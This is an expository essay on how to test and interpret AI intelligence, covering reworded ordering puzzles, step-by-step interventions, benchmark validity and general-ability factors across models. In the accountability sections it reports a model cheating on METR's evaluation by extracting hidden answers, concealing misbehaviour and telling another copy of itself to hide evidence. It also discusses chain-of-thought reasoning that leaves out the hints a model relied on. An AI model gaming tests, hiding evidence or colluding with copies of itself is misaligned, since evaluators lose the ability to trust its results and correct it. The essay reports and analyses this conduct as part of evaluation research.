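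The main test is a puzzle about people standing in a line. A program called a problem generator puts names in a random order and writes one sentence about each pair of neighbours, such as "James is in front of Andrew". It then shuffles the sentences and adds a question about whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. Half of the correct answers are "yes" and half are "no". The program can mark the answers because it set the order of the line.

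The program then writes a matched presentation, a second version of the same puzzle with the same answer. It turns some of the sentences around, so that "James is in front of Andrew" becomes "Andrew is behind James", and shuffles everything again. The line can grow from 4 names to 1,024 without changing the rule for solving the puzzle. Jiang and Zhai used 200 pairs at each length.

To meet the competence condition, a model has to answer every presentation of every puzzle in the family correctly. With two presentations, each pair has one of three outcomes:

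- R is the share of pairs in which the model gets both versions right.
- D is the share in which it gets both wrong.
- U is the share in which it gets exactly one right.

The three shares add up to 1. The model earns full marks on the pairs in R and half marks on the pairs in U, so its mean accuracy is R + U/2. The only possible answers are "yes" and "no", so the model gives the same answer twice when it is right both times or wrong both times. Its invariance is therefore R + D.

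With 1,024 names, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had an R of 56.8 percent, a D of 10.5 percent and a U of 32.7 percent, so in nearly a third of the pairs, whether it was right depended on the wording. Its mean accuracy was 56.8 + 32.7/2, or about 73.1 percent, and its invariance was 56.8 + 10.5, or 67.3 percent.

Mean accuracy alone could not have revealed this. A model that scores 73.1 percent on each version could have an R anywhere from 46.2 percent, if its mistakes overlap as little as possible, to 73.1 percent, if it gets the same puzzles right both times. Across all lengths, GPT-5-mini scored 70 percent on the original wording and 72 percent on the new one, but it went from right to wrong on 278 pairs and from wrong to right on 314.

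Invariance can mislead as well. A system that answered "yes" to everything would have an R and a D of 50 percent each, so it would be perfectly invariant but no more accurate than a coin. The small model Qwen3.5-9B was close to this. With eight names it gave the same answer to both versions 75 percent of the time, but its accuracy was below 60 percent. Jiang and Zhai correct for such habits by estimating how often a model would agree with itself if it gave its usual proportion of "yes" answers at random. If q is that proportion, the expected agreement is

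q² + (1 − q)²

For a system that says "yes" 90 percent of the time, this agreement is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82 percent. They rescale invariance so that this level counts as 0 and perfect agreement as 1. Averaged over all lengths, Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.00 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.75, but GPT-4.1's score fell to 0.30 with 1,024 names.

#### What caused the changes in the answers

A model may give different answers to the same question, so Jiang and Zhai also sent the original puzzles twice. Across all lengths, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer 96.4 percent of the time when the puzzles were identical, but only 87.9 percent of the time when they were matched. Chance variation therefore explains only part of the disagreement between answers to matched puzzles.

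Shuffling the sentences hardly affected the accuracy of the GPT models. Turning all the sentences around reduced accuracy by a further 9 points for GPT-4.1 and 11 for GPT-5, which suggests that the models had trouble treating "in front of" and "behind" as opposites. Replacing those words with "left" and "right" had an even less predictable effect. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original presentation fell from 93 to 71 percent, and the model answered "yes" to 78 percent of the questions. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy rose from 81 to 86 percent.

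#### More time to reason

The scores of GPT-4.1 and the other models described so far come from tests without extended reasoning. Jiang and Zhai also tested GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model that can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, at four levels of effort:

| GPT-5.4 | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, new wording | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, 4 to 1,024 names | 77.1% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
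| Low effort, 4 to 1,024 names | 97.7% | 96.9% | 96.0% |
| Medium effort, 4 to 1,024 names | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| High effort, 4 to 1,024 names | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| High effort, 2,048 names | 94.0% | 65.0% | 67.0% |

Reasoning removed nearly all the errors in puzzles with up to 1,024 names. Length may not be the only cause of the failure at 2,048 names. In the shorter puzzles given to this model, the sentences that the program turned around described one continuous stretch at the end of the line, whereas in the longest puzzles they were scattered along it.

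Jiang and Zhai conclude that even strong models fail the competence condition, but the condition is very strict if taken literally. With high effort, GPT-5.4 gave different answers in only about 11 of 1,800 pairs with up to 1,024 names, and a careful person would probably also make mistakes over that many puzzles. Reporting where R falls, and how fast, is more informative than reporting whether a model passes. Jiang and Zhai also prefer this to reporting a single breaking point, because a model scoring near the pass mark might cross it at a different length if they repeated the test.

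They admit the puzzle has a shortcut. The question is always about the two people at the ends of the line, and each of them appears in only one sentence. If Heather's only sentence is "Heather is in front of Charles", she must be at the front, and a solver who has noticed the pattern can ignore the other 1,022 sentences. Success with 1,024 names is therefore not evidence of a long chain of inferences. Failure still counts against a model, since both the shortcut and the full method give the right answer. But it does not show that the chain was too long for the model to follow.

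Jiang and Zhai tried the same approach on a second kind of puzzle, in which a model must decide whether a conclusion follows from a set of if-then rules. With 32 rules, all eight models they tested scored within four points of chance on the original wording. They tested no Claude or Gemini models and no OpenAI model later than GPT-5.4, so their results do not show how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

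### Changing the steps before the answer

A tester can also intervene on the steps that lead to an answer, which is one way to approach disputes like the one over the scrambled alphabet. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) do this in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* for models that accept images and video as well as text. They divide each task into smaller ones and record each one's prerequisites, meaning the other tasks it depends on. For example, a model has to read the dice in a photograph correctly before it can add them up.

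For each prerequisite, the tester can put the correct answer into the prompt, put in a wrong answer, or add nothing. Hu and colleagues define the causal capability of a model on task X as

Cap(X; a) = P(X is correct | do(prerequisites = a))

Here a is the state in which the tester places all the prerequisites. This gives three quantities:

- Natural capability is the model's success rate without any help.
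- Intrinsic capability is its success rate when the tester supplies the correct answers to the prerequisites.
- Resilience capability is its success rate when the tester supplies wrong ones.

If a model succeeds much more often when it is given the correct answers to earlier steps, its failures came mostly from those steps. If its success rate stays low, the model has trouble with the task itself.

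Hu and colleagues tested 12 models on a new benchmark, CADET, which divides 10 tasks into 46 smaller ones. The models did worst on what the researchers class as cognitive tasks, with an average success rate of 41 percent. When the models were given correct results from the earlier steps, this rose to 72 percent, so more than half of the errors had come from those steps. On tasks about the order of events, the rate rose only from 46 to 61 percent. The models had more persistent trouble with time and space than with reasoning, though an ordinary benchmark would have made reasoning look like their greatest weakness.

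One prerequisite often matters much more than the others. In one task, supplying the answer to a single earlier step raised success on the final step from 27 to 65 percent. Hu and colleagues measure such a gain as a share of the original failures, which here is (0.65 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27), or about 52 percent. Supplying only the most useful prerequisite produced 84 percent of the improvement from supplying them all. That prerequisite was rarely the step the models found hardest, so a tester could not have identified it by scoring each step separately.

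Wrong answers reduced every model's success on perception and spatial tasks, but on cognitive tasks they helped 10 of the 12 models. Hu and colleagues think that even a wrong answer can guide a model by showing it how to structure the problem. Some of the help from correct answers may come about in the same way. In long tasks that required planning a series of actions, wrong answers eventually helped about as much as right ones. Intrinsic capability may therefore overstate what a model can do alone, just as a model's success at long division would if the prompt set out the steps.

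### Objections to changing the task

Critics of these experiments often say that the changed task was harder. Wu and colleagues accept that they could not always rule this out. For example, musicians often find a note in a transposed tune by recalling the original note and then shifting it, which adds a step. Critics raised the same objection to *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Apple researchers made puzzles longer until models failed.

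The best reply is to look for patterns that difficulty cannot explain. GPT-4 scored 74 percent in base sixteen and 60 percent in base eight, but only 57 percent in base eleven and 39 percent in base nine. Base sixteen needs six extra digits and base eleven needs only one, so base sixteen should be harder. But programmers often use bases eight and sixteen, so they are more common in a model's training data. Similarly, if "left" and "right" were harder than "in front of" and "behind", GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-27B should both have done worse with them, but Qwen3.5-27B did better. These comparisons suggest that familiarity mattered, but they do not show that it explains all of any particular drop.

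People also do worse on unfamiliar versions of a task. Most adults would make mistakes adding in base nine if they had only a few seconds for each sum, but nobody would conclude that they cannot add. Wu and colleagues suspect that people would succeed with enough time to think and correct themselves, but they did not test any people. Lewis and Mitchell did, and found that people did well with the scrambled alphabet.

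It is fair to give models time as well. GPT-5.4's invariance was 79 percent without reasoning and 99 percent when it could reason at length, so the first result alone would make it look unreliable. A person who is slow in base nine but gets the sums right has met the condition, and so has a model that needs several thousand words of working to get them right. Failure under time pressure is weak evidence against either.

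Choosing which changes to make also depends on a theory of the ability, because calling a change irrelevant assumes a view of what the ability is. Jiang and Zhai replaced "in front of" and "behind" with two invented words, "vorpward" and "morpward", and explained that they were opposites. Every model they tried on this version gave consistent answers barely more often than chance. This is a serious failure if the ability is following any stated order, but if it is understanding descriptions written in English, the new version tests something else.

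A tester can also overlook the feature a model relies on. In an earlier version of the puzzle, the program introduced the people in the order they stood, so the list of names revealed the answer. A version of Qwen3.5-9B trained on these puzzles scored at least 99 percent at every length with both the original and the new wording, because both kept the names in that order. When Jiang and Zhai shuffled the names, its accuracy fell to 62 percent with the original wording and 66 percent with the new one.

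This objection applies to every test, since an ordinary benchmark also assumes that its questions represent some ability. Changing the task at least makes the assumption explicit. Someone who thinks the tester chose the wrong changes can name others that the system should survive, and try them. This is how the ordered list was discovered, and the discovery settled the matter, which further argument about the original scores could not have done.

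Finally, no finite number of changes can prove that a system has mastered a rule, as Jiang and Zhai acknowledge. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3.5-9B on puzzles about six other relations, including seniority and order of arrival, until it scored 100 percent on them. Its accuracy on "in front of" and "behind" stayed at 56 percent. A tester who had tried only the six relations might have concluded that the model had learned to put things in order.

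As with repeated trials, a perfect record supports a claim only about the range of puzzles the tester drew from. GPT-5.4's results at 2,048 names show how much this limit can matter. Anyone who wants to make a broader claim has to add longer lines, other relations or new wordings to the generator and test the system again.

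## What accountability adds

Accountability can apply to a result, to the reasons behind a decision, or to whoever has to answer for the consequences. A hospital can publish death rates among each heart surgeon's patients, along with a method that outsiders can check. It can also make surgeons explain to colleagues why they operated, and expect them to change course if they can't. A negligent surgeon may lose her licence.

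The strict definition of demonstrated intelligence requires only an accountable result, meaning a record that others can check and dispute. Some philosophers hold that nothing is fully intelligent unless it can also answer for its reasons or cares about getting things right.

### Accountable results

A test result is accountable if the method is public, someone independent can check it, and the testers fixed the scoring rules before they saw the answers. METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a result can depend on the rules. While METR was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

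METR calculated the horizon with these attempts scored in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

To see why the estimates differ so much, suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success, and 50 percent if the tester ignores those four attempts.

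Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieves within the rules. Counting it as success also gives credit for finding flaws in the test, a skill the task was not meant to measure. Leaving out the attempts where the model cheated assumes that it would have done as well on them as on the others, though it may cheat mainly when it is stuck. In METR's case, leaving them out also removed all the data on several of the longest and most informative tasks.

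METR already had a standard rule, so nobody could choose the most convenient of the three figures, the highest of which was more than twenty times the lowest. But a fixed rule does not make a figure accurate, and METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. It relied partly on other test scores, supplied by OpenAI, to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

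METR's independence was also limited. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR understood that the staff would check only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions after their review. OpenAI could still have legally blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal accountability.

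#### The disputed enzyme discovery

A scientific discovery has no scoring rule, which makes it harder to establish what an AI system did. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 23, 2026), Anthropic announced that Claude had made a discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes and picked 20 for closer study. Next to one of the genes, an agent noticed short, repeating DNA sequences like those in CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have turned into a gene-editing tool. Human scientists did the laboratory experiments, and nobody yet knows what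 the enzyme system does.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he had shared drafts of his dissertation and of an unpublished manuscript with Claude. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them. It also said it knew of no published work describing the system.

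The agents may have found the pattern independently, the model may have learned about it from Mestre's work, or Anthropic's scientists may have guided the search more than the announcement suggests. Mestre thinks the last explanation is more plausible than a leak, and accepts that he cannot show that Anthropic took his work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases but did not publish their exact prompts, so outsiders cannot tell how far the instructions narrowed the search.

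Scientific credit is a separate question from what Claude can do. A pupil who works out Pythagoras' theorem without help shows real ability, even though the theorem has been known for about 2,500 years. If Claude's agents had no access to Mestre's findings, his earlier work does not diminish their achievement, and it suggests that the pattern they found is real. Anthropic could make its claim more accountable by publishing the prompts and the agents' logs, and by letting an outsider search the training data for Mestre's drafts. The evidence so far shows that a team of biologists and AI agents found something interesting, but it is much less clear how much of the credit belongs to the agents.

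### Being able to give reasons

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the American philosopher Robert Brandom explains thought and language through the practice of giving and asking for reasons. On his account, a speaker who asserts something commits herself to it and takes on a responsibility to justify it if challenged. If she can justify it, she is entitled to it. Listeners keep score of what each speaker is committed and entitled to.

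Suppose Ann tells a friend that the bridge is closed. Brandom describes three ways in which her claim can be related to others:

- Commitment to one claim can bring commitment to another. If the bridge is closed, Ann is also committed to saying that the number 12 bus can't cross it.
- Entitlement to one claim can support entitlement to another without guaranteeing that it is true. Ann saw that the barrier was down, which is a good reason to think the bridge is closed, although the barrier could be faulty.
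- Commitment to one claim can rule out entitlement to another. Ann can't be entitled to say that the bridge is closed if she is also committed to saying that cars are crossing it.

If her friend has just driven across the bridge, Ann has to explain the conflict or withdraw her claim. Brandom contrasts such a speaker with a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as a person, but it does not treat "red" as implying "coloured" or as ruling out "green", so he denies that it has the concept. He says the parrot lacks "sapience", which he associates with understanding or intelligence and distinguishes from the mere awareness that people share with animals such as cats.

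Much of this can be tested. An examiner can ask what follows from a claim, offer evidence against it and see whether the speaker withdraws it, which amounts to a counterfactual intervention in conversation. Language models can do much of what this tests, so they clearly differ from the parrot. It is less clear that they undertake commitments. A model may defend a claim in one conversation and its opposite in the next, and it cannot detect the conflict unless its harness gives it a memory.

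Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, sets a higher standard in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He distinguishes reckoning, the kind of calculation that computers excel at, from judgment, which is careful thought that fits the situation and is grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. To exercise judgment, a system must grasp that its representations are about a world that may differ from how they describe it.

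For example, a program may calculate the right dose of a drug for the weight on a patient's chart. If that weight is wrong, a good nurse will see that the chart does not match the patient in front of her. She corrects the chart because she cares about what happens to the patient. Smith borrows the philosopher John Haugeland's complaint that computers don't "give a damn".

A defender of the demonstrated view can test part of this by putting errors in the charts and checking whether the program notices them. If the program catches as many errors as the nurse, the remaining difference is that she cares. That may well be a good reason to prefer her in an emergency that nobody has planned for. But Smith's main practical worry is that people will use reckoning systems in situations that call for judgment, which is a worry about reliance as much as about intelligence.

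### Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, researchers call the reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. They can test this by asking a question twice and adding a hint the second time, such as a note that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C but never mentions the professor, it has probably left out the real reason.

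In such an experiment in 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that when reasoning models relied on a hint, they mentioned it less than 20 percent of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). Another group found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that the group tested only one kind of hint.

Other tests change the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four, which Lanham and colleagues devised in 2023:

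- Ask for the answer without any reasoning. If the answer is the same, the model may not have needed the reasoning.
- Insert a mistake into the reasoning. If the model was relying on it, the answer should change.
- Reword the reasoning but keep its meaning. The answer should stay the same.
- Replace the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer survives, the content of the reasoning probably did not matter.

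The results seem to depend on how much the model needs the written steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two analyses from 2025 which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. It also cites Boppana and colleagues (2026), who found that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. This makes sense because a model that multiplies two long numbers on the page uses the written steps to calculate, whereas a model that can produce the answer without them can write anything. This difference may help explain the poor results with hints, because a hint supplies an answer without any work.

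*It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a test that treats a stated reason as a prediction. If a model's stated reason for rejecting a loan application is the applicant's low income, the tester can raise the income and submit the application again. If the model still rejects it, low income cannot have been the whole reason.

People also give unfaithful reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the right, but none mentioned its position, and almost all denied that the position had influenced them. We wouldn't conclude from this that the shoppers lacked intelligence. Unfaithful reasoning is therefore weak evidence against a model's ability, though it is a strong reason not to accept the model's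 account of how it reached an answer.

### Answering to expert critics

A system that gives poor accounts of its own reasoning might still respond well to criticism of its work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with the research questions behind two papers. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have memorised or looked up the findings. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and access to computers for experiments. The original authors, who could judge the work in detail, then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

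The agents did all the engineering, including fixing crashed servers and running hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer objected that an agent had concluded from a few failed methods that no method of that kind could work.

Kirgis and colleagues had also given the agents AI reviewers to consult. In about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the experts later made. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, although they needed to rethink their data and methods. They gave serious objections about as much weight as minor ones, and relied too heavily on the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

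The agents were quite accountable in one respect. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. In Brandom's terms, they were good at withdrawing commitments they were not entitled to, but poor at earning entitlement to better ones. That weakness was a failure of ability, since responding to criticism is part of doing research.

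The study covered only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach. A further run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness, produced nearly all the same failures. The AI reviewers rejected almost everything, so it is also unclear whether they can recognise good research.

### Answering for the consequences

When an AI system makes a mistake, a person or company is usually accountable for it. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #161 Part 1* that the Oklahoma Supreme Court allows people to use AI without disclosing it but holds them fully responsible for the contents. This rule gives people a reason to check what a system produces.

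Accountability does not change what a system can do. Suppose a company sells two copies of the same tax program, one with a promise to pay any penalties and one without. The promise is a good reason to buy the first copy, but both copies calculate the same tax.

However, responsibility can affect how well people think. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people tend to think more carefully if they know in advance that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. Accountability of this kind helps people use an ability they already have, much as a quiet room does, so a fair test may need to provide it.

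### An animal, a child, an unknown prover and a liar

In 2002, researchers at Oxford reported that Betty, a New Caledonian crow, had bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. In 2016, another group found that wild-caught crows bend twigs in a similar way, which made her behaviour look less like a sudden insight. Betty could not explain what she had done, and nobody would hold her responsible for it, but other researchers could challenge the record without an answer from her.

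A four-year-old who finishes a difficult jigsaw puzzle may explain it only by saying "because it goes there". In a year or two she may learn to give better reasons, which will be a further ability, but she could already do the puzzle without it. If intelligence required giving good reasons or being responsible for consequences, neither she nor the crow would have any.

In 2011, an anonymous user of the website 4chan worked on a puzzle about the shortest way to watch a television series in every possible order. The user proved that a viewer with n episodes would have to watch at least

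n! + (n − 1)! + (n − 2)! + n − 3

episodes in total, where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. For 14 episodes, this comes to 93,884,313,611. Mathematicians noticed the proof in 2018, checked it and wrote it up, with "Anonymous 4chan Poster" as the first author. Nobody could question the poster or hold them to anything, but the proof was still good evidence that someone had considerable mathematical ability. It could not show that this person was the poster, who might have copied it from a friend. As with the enzymes, checking a result is easier than establishing who produced it.

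An argument can be checked even if no person understands all of it. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean, and Anthropic later used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines. Nobody could read 17.4 million lines carefully, but a computer can check them without any explanation from the prover. People still have to confirm that the statement at the top is the theorem they wanted.

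A skilled liar is the hardest case for the view that intelligence requires honest reasons. A swindler who sells worthless shares to a suspicious accountant has to remember everything he has claimed, anticipate her questions and avoid contradicting himself. This takes intelligence, which is part of what makes him dangerous. He is very good at keeping score in Brandom's sense, yet the reasons he gives are not his real ones, and he plans to leave the country before anyone can hold him responsible.

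METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol concealed misbehaviour, and that incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by the model to tell another copy of itself to hide evidence. It would be odd to call the model less intelligent for this, but people have good reason to trust it less, and to trust its test results less. METR warns that if a future model appears to misbehave much less, it may only have learned to avoid detection.

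### Intelligence and warranted trust

These cases support the view that accountability is mainly a condition for warranted trust. A patient may trust a surgeon because of her record, because she can explain why an operation is necessary, and because she would lose her licence if she were negligent. Her record is most useful for routine operations, where past success is a good guide. Her explanation matters more if the patient's condition is unusual, and the threat of losing her licence gives her a motive to be careful. By contrast, people trust a thermometer on its record alone.

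Of the three kinds of accountability, only an accountable result belongs in the definition of demonstrated intelligence, and it is there because of the word "demonstrated". A crow that bends a wire with nobody watching may be as clever as Betty, but it has not demonstrated its intelligence. The condition therefore applies to the claim that a system is intelligent and to the evidence for that claim, but adds nothing to the intelligence itself.

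Brandom could reply that the crow and the swindler have different kinds of intelligence, and that only the swindler has the kind that involves concepts. That may be right, but it does not require another condition in the definition. A system can give reasons and respond to challenges well or badly, so a tester can examine these abilities like any other, by repeating and varying the challenges.

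## From a score on a task to a general capacity

Suppose a tutoring program answers 90 of 100 arithmetic questions correctly. A parent wants to know whether it is good at arithmetic, and an investor wants to know whether it is intelligent. Neither can tell from the score alone, and the investor has to assume much more than the parent.

Getting from the score to a claim about general intelligence takes three steps:

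- From the score to skill at this kind of question. This assumes that the questions are a fair sample of their kind, that the marking is right, and that the program had not seen the answers.
- From that skill to an ability in arithmetic. This assumes that the program succeeded by doing arithmetic and not by exploiting some feature of the questions.
- From arithmetic to general intelligence. This assumes that, in systems of this kind, ability in arithmetic goes together with many other abilities.

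Asking more questions of the same kind helps justify inferring a skill from a score, and deliberately changing the questions helps justify inferring an ability. But arithmetic questions alone cannot justify inferring general intelligence, which requires evidence about other tasks and other systems.

Even the step from a score to a skill can fail, because an average can hide large differences between topics. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, cite a score of 54 percent on a mathematics benchmark where scores on individual topics ranged from 27 to 74 percent. They also used software that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of labelled concepts to examine what ten popular benchmarks cover. Coverage was very uneven, with discussions of English Premier League football among the most heavily covered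 concepts and 314 concepts, some of them legal, missing entirely.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property its makers claim it measures. The American psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for properties that nobody can observe directly. Psychologists have no direct measurement of anxiety, for example, to check a questionnaire against. Cronbach and Meehl proposed working out what a theory of the property predicts and checking those predictions. A theory of anxiety might predict that scores on an anxiety test rise before an exam. If they don't, either the test or the theory is wrong, and it may be hard to tell which.

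Almost any test should agree with other tests of the same property (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of different properties (discriminant validity). If a new arithmetic test ranks pupils exactly as a vocabulary test does, it may not be measuring arithmetic, even if it also agrees closely with other arithmetic tests.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, asked 29 experts to review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. They divided each benchmark into the phenomenon it is meant to measure, the task and the scoring. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is mathematical reasoning in several steps, the task is answering school word problems, and the scoring checks whether the final answer matches exactly. The reviewers found that:

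- 78 percent of the papers defined the phenomenon, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.
- 53 percent gave some evidence of construct validity.
- 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
- Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks.

The 53 percent figure is a generous count, since it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design was more realistic than earlier ones. The percentages are also approximate, because pairs of reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately.

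Bean and colleagues point out that reusing questions from human exams, as many developers do, can weaken a benchmark. If pupils sit an exam without calculators, the examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score may not predict how it would do with larger numbers.

### Why one score predicts others in people

In 1904, the English psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists measure this tendency with a correlation, which is 1 if two scores rise together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The average correlation across a wide range of mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023).

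Factor analysis is a statistical method that summarises many correlations with a few underlying quantities, called factors. In the simplest version, a person's score on a test is

score = λ × g + the rest

Here g is the person's level on a factor common to all the tests, and λ, the test's loading, is how strongly the test depends on it. The rest of the score comes from factors specific to the test and from luck. If all the scores are on a standard scale, λ² is the share of the differences between people on that test that g accounts for. With a loading of 0.7, that share is 49 percent. The correlation between two such tests would be 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, which is about what psychologists find. In people, g typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences across a set of tests.

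This makes it reasonable, if rather uncertain, to infer a person's general ability from one ability. Someone who is very good at arithmetic probably also reads better than average. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, adds that different sets of tests produce almost the same factor, which predicts education and performance at work.

None of this shows that the mind contains a single general ability. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a single cause that would explain it. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the pattern could arise without such a cause. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated processes, and each test draws on 60 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 36 processes, so their correlation will be about 36/60, or 0.6, although no process is general. Abilities may also help one another develop, as when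 a child who reads well learns more from a mathematics textbook.

#### A calculator among the pupils

Whatever its cause, the factor describes how the members of a population differ from one another. Suppose four pupils take tests of arithmetic and vocabulary:

| | Arithmetic | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | 40 | 45 |
| Leo | 55 | 50 |
| Zoe | 70 | 75 |
| Sam | 85 | 80 |

The correlation between the arithmetic and vocabulary scores is 0.96. The straight line that best fits these scores predicts that someone who gets 100 in arithmetic will get about 95 in vocabulary, but a pocket calculator gets 100 in arithmetic and 0 in vocabulary.

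The line describes the pupils well. Their scores probably rise together because some of them are older, healthier or better taught, which affects both subjects. None of these factors explains why a calculator is good at arithmetic. Testing a thousand calculators would not help, because they would all score 0 in vocabulary, and scores that are all the same cannot correlate with anything.

### A common factor across AI models

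Researchers have to test many AI models to find out whether scores on different tests correlate. Ilić and Gignac took the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests from a public website, after removing near-duplicates. All the tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 75 percent across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Krakauer obtained 90 percent with a closely related method, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks.

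These shares are well above the 40 to 50 percent found in people. Ilić and Gignac suggest that this is partly because benchmarks have many more questions and models do not get tired, so luck affects the scores less. Their tests were also fairly similar to one another, and none measured spatial ability. For this reason they called the factor "artificial general ability" rather than "artificial general intelligence".

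#### Age, size and shared training

Among children aged 4 to 14, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Release date may play a similar role in studies of AI models, since newer models are usually better at everything. Krakauer found that release date accounted for 47 to 72 percent of the differences in scores on individual benchmarks. When he subtracted this trend, the common factor's share fell from 90 to 77 percent, so release date explains only part of the pattern.

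The general factor may also reflect model size. In Ilić and Gignac's data, it had a correlation of 0.54 with a model's number of parameters. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) argues that ordinary factor analysis often measures little more than size. In Kearns's alternative statistical model, size influences several separate capabilities, which in turn influence the scores, with some measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard, this model had no dominant factor, and it predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than methods that estimate performance from trends in scale.

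Whether to subtract the effect of size depends on why larger models score higher. If they merely memorise more of every test, size inflates the correlations. But if a larger network is what makes a model generally able, subtracting its effect removes the general capacity the researcher is looking for. Correlations cannot show which explanation is right, or separate either one from the effect of shared training data, since most language models learn from much the same text and developers aim for high scores on the same benchmarks.

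Krakauer believes that models are becoming more specialised. The first component accounted for 92 percent of the differences among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64 percent among four models from after September 2024, when models that reason at length began to appear. He acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm this. He also reports that once the common factor is removed, most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks are negative, with an average of −0.24. This is weak evidence of specialisation, because the five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to nearly zero. With five benchmarks, that alone makes the average correlation about −1/4.

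#### Different labels, similar rankings

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested the convergent and discriminant validity of 56 benchmarks, which they gave to 53 models. They labelled each benchmark with the concept it was supposed to measure, such as reasoning or knowledge, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. If the labels are right, two reasoning benchmarks should agree with each other more than either agrees with a knowledge benchmark.

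For capabilities, benchmarks with different labels frequently agreed as strongly as those with the same label. For safety, even benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly, perhaps because researchers mean different things by words such as "bias". Sometimes two benchmarks agreed more because of a shared format than a shared subject. One common measure of bias, BBQ-accuracy, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues note that it is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for new commercial models.

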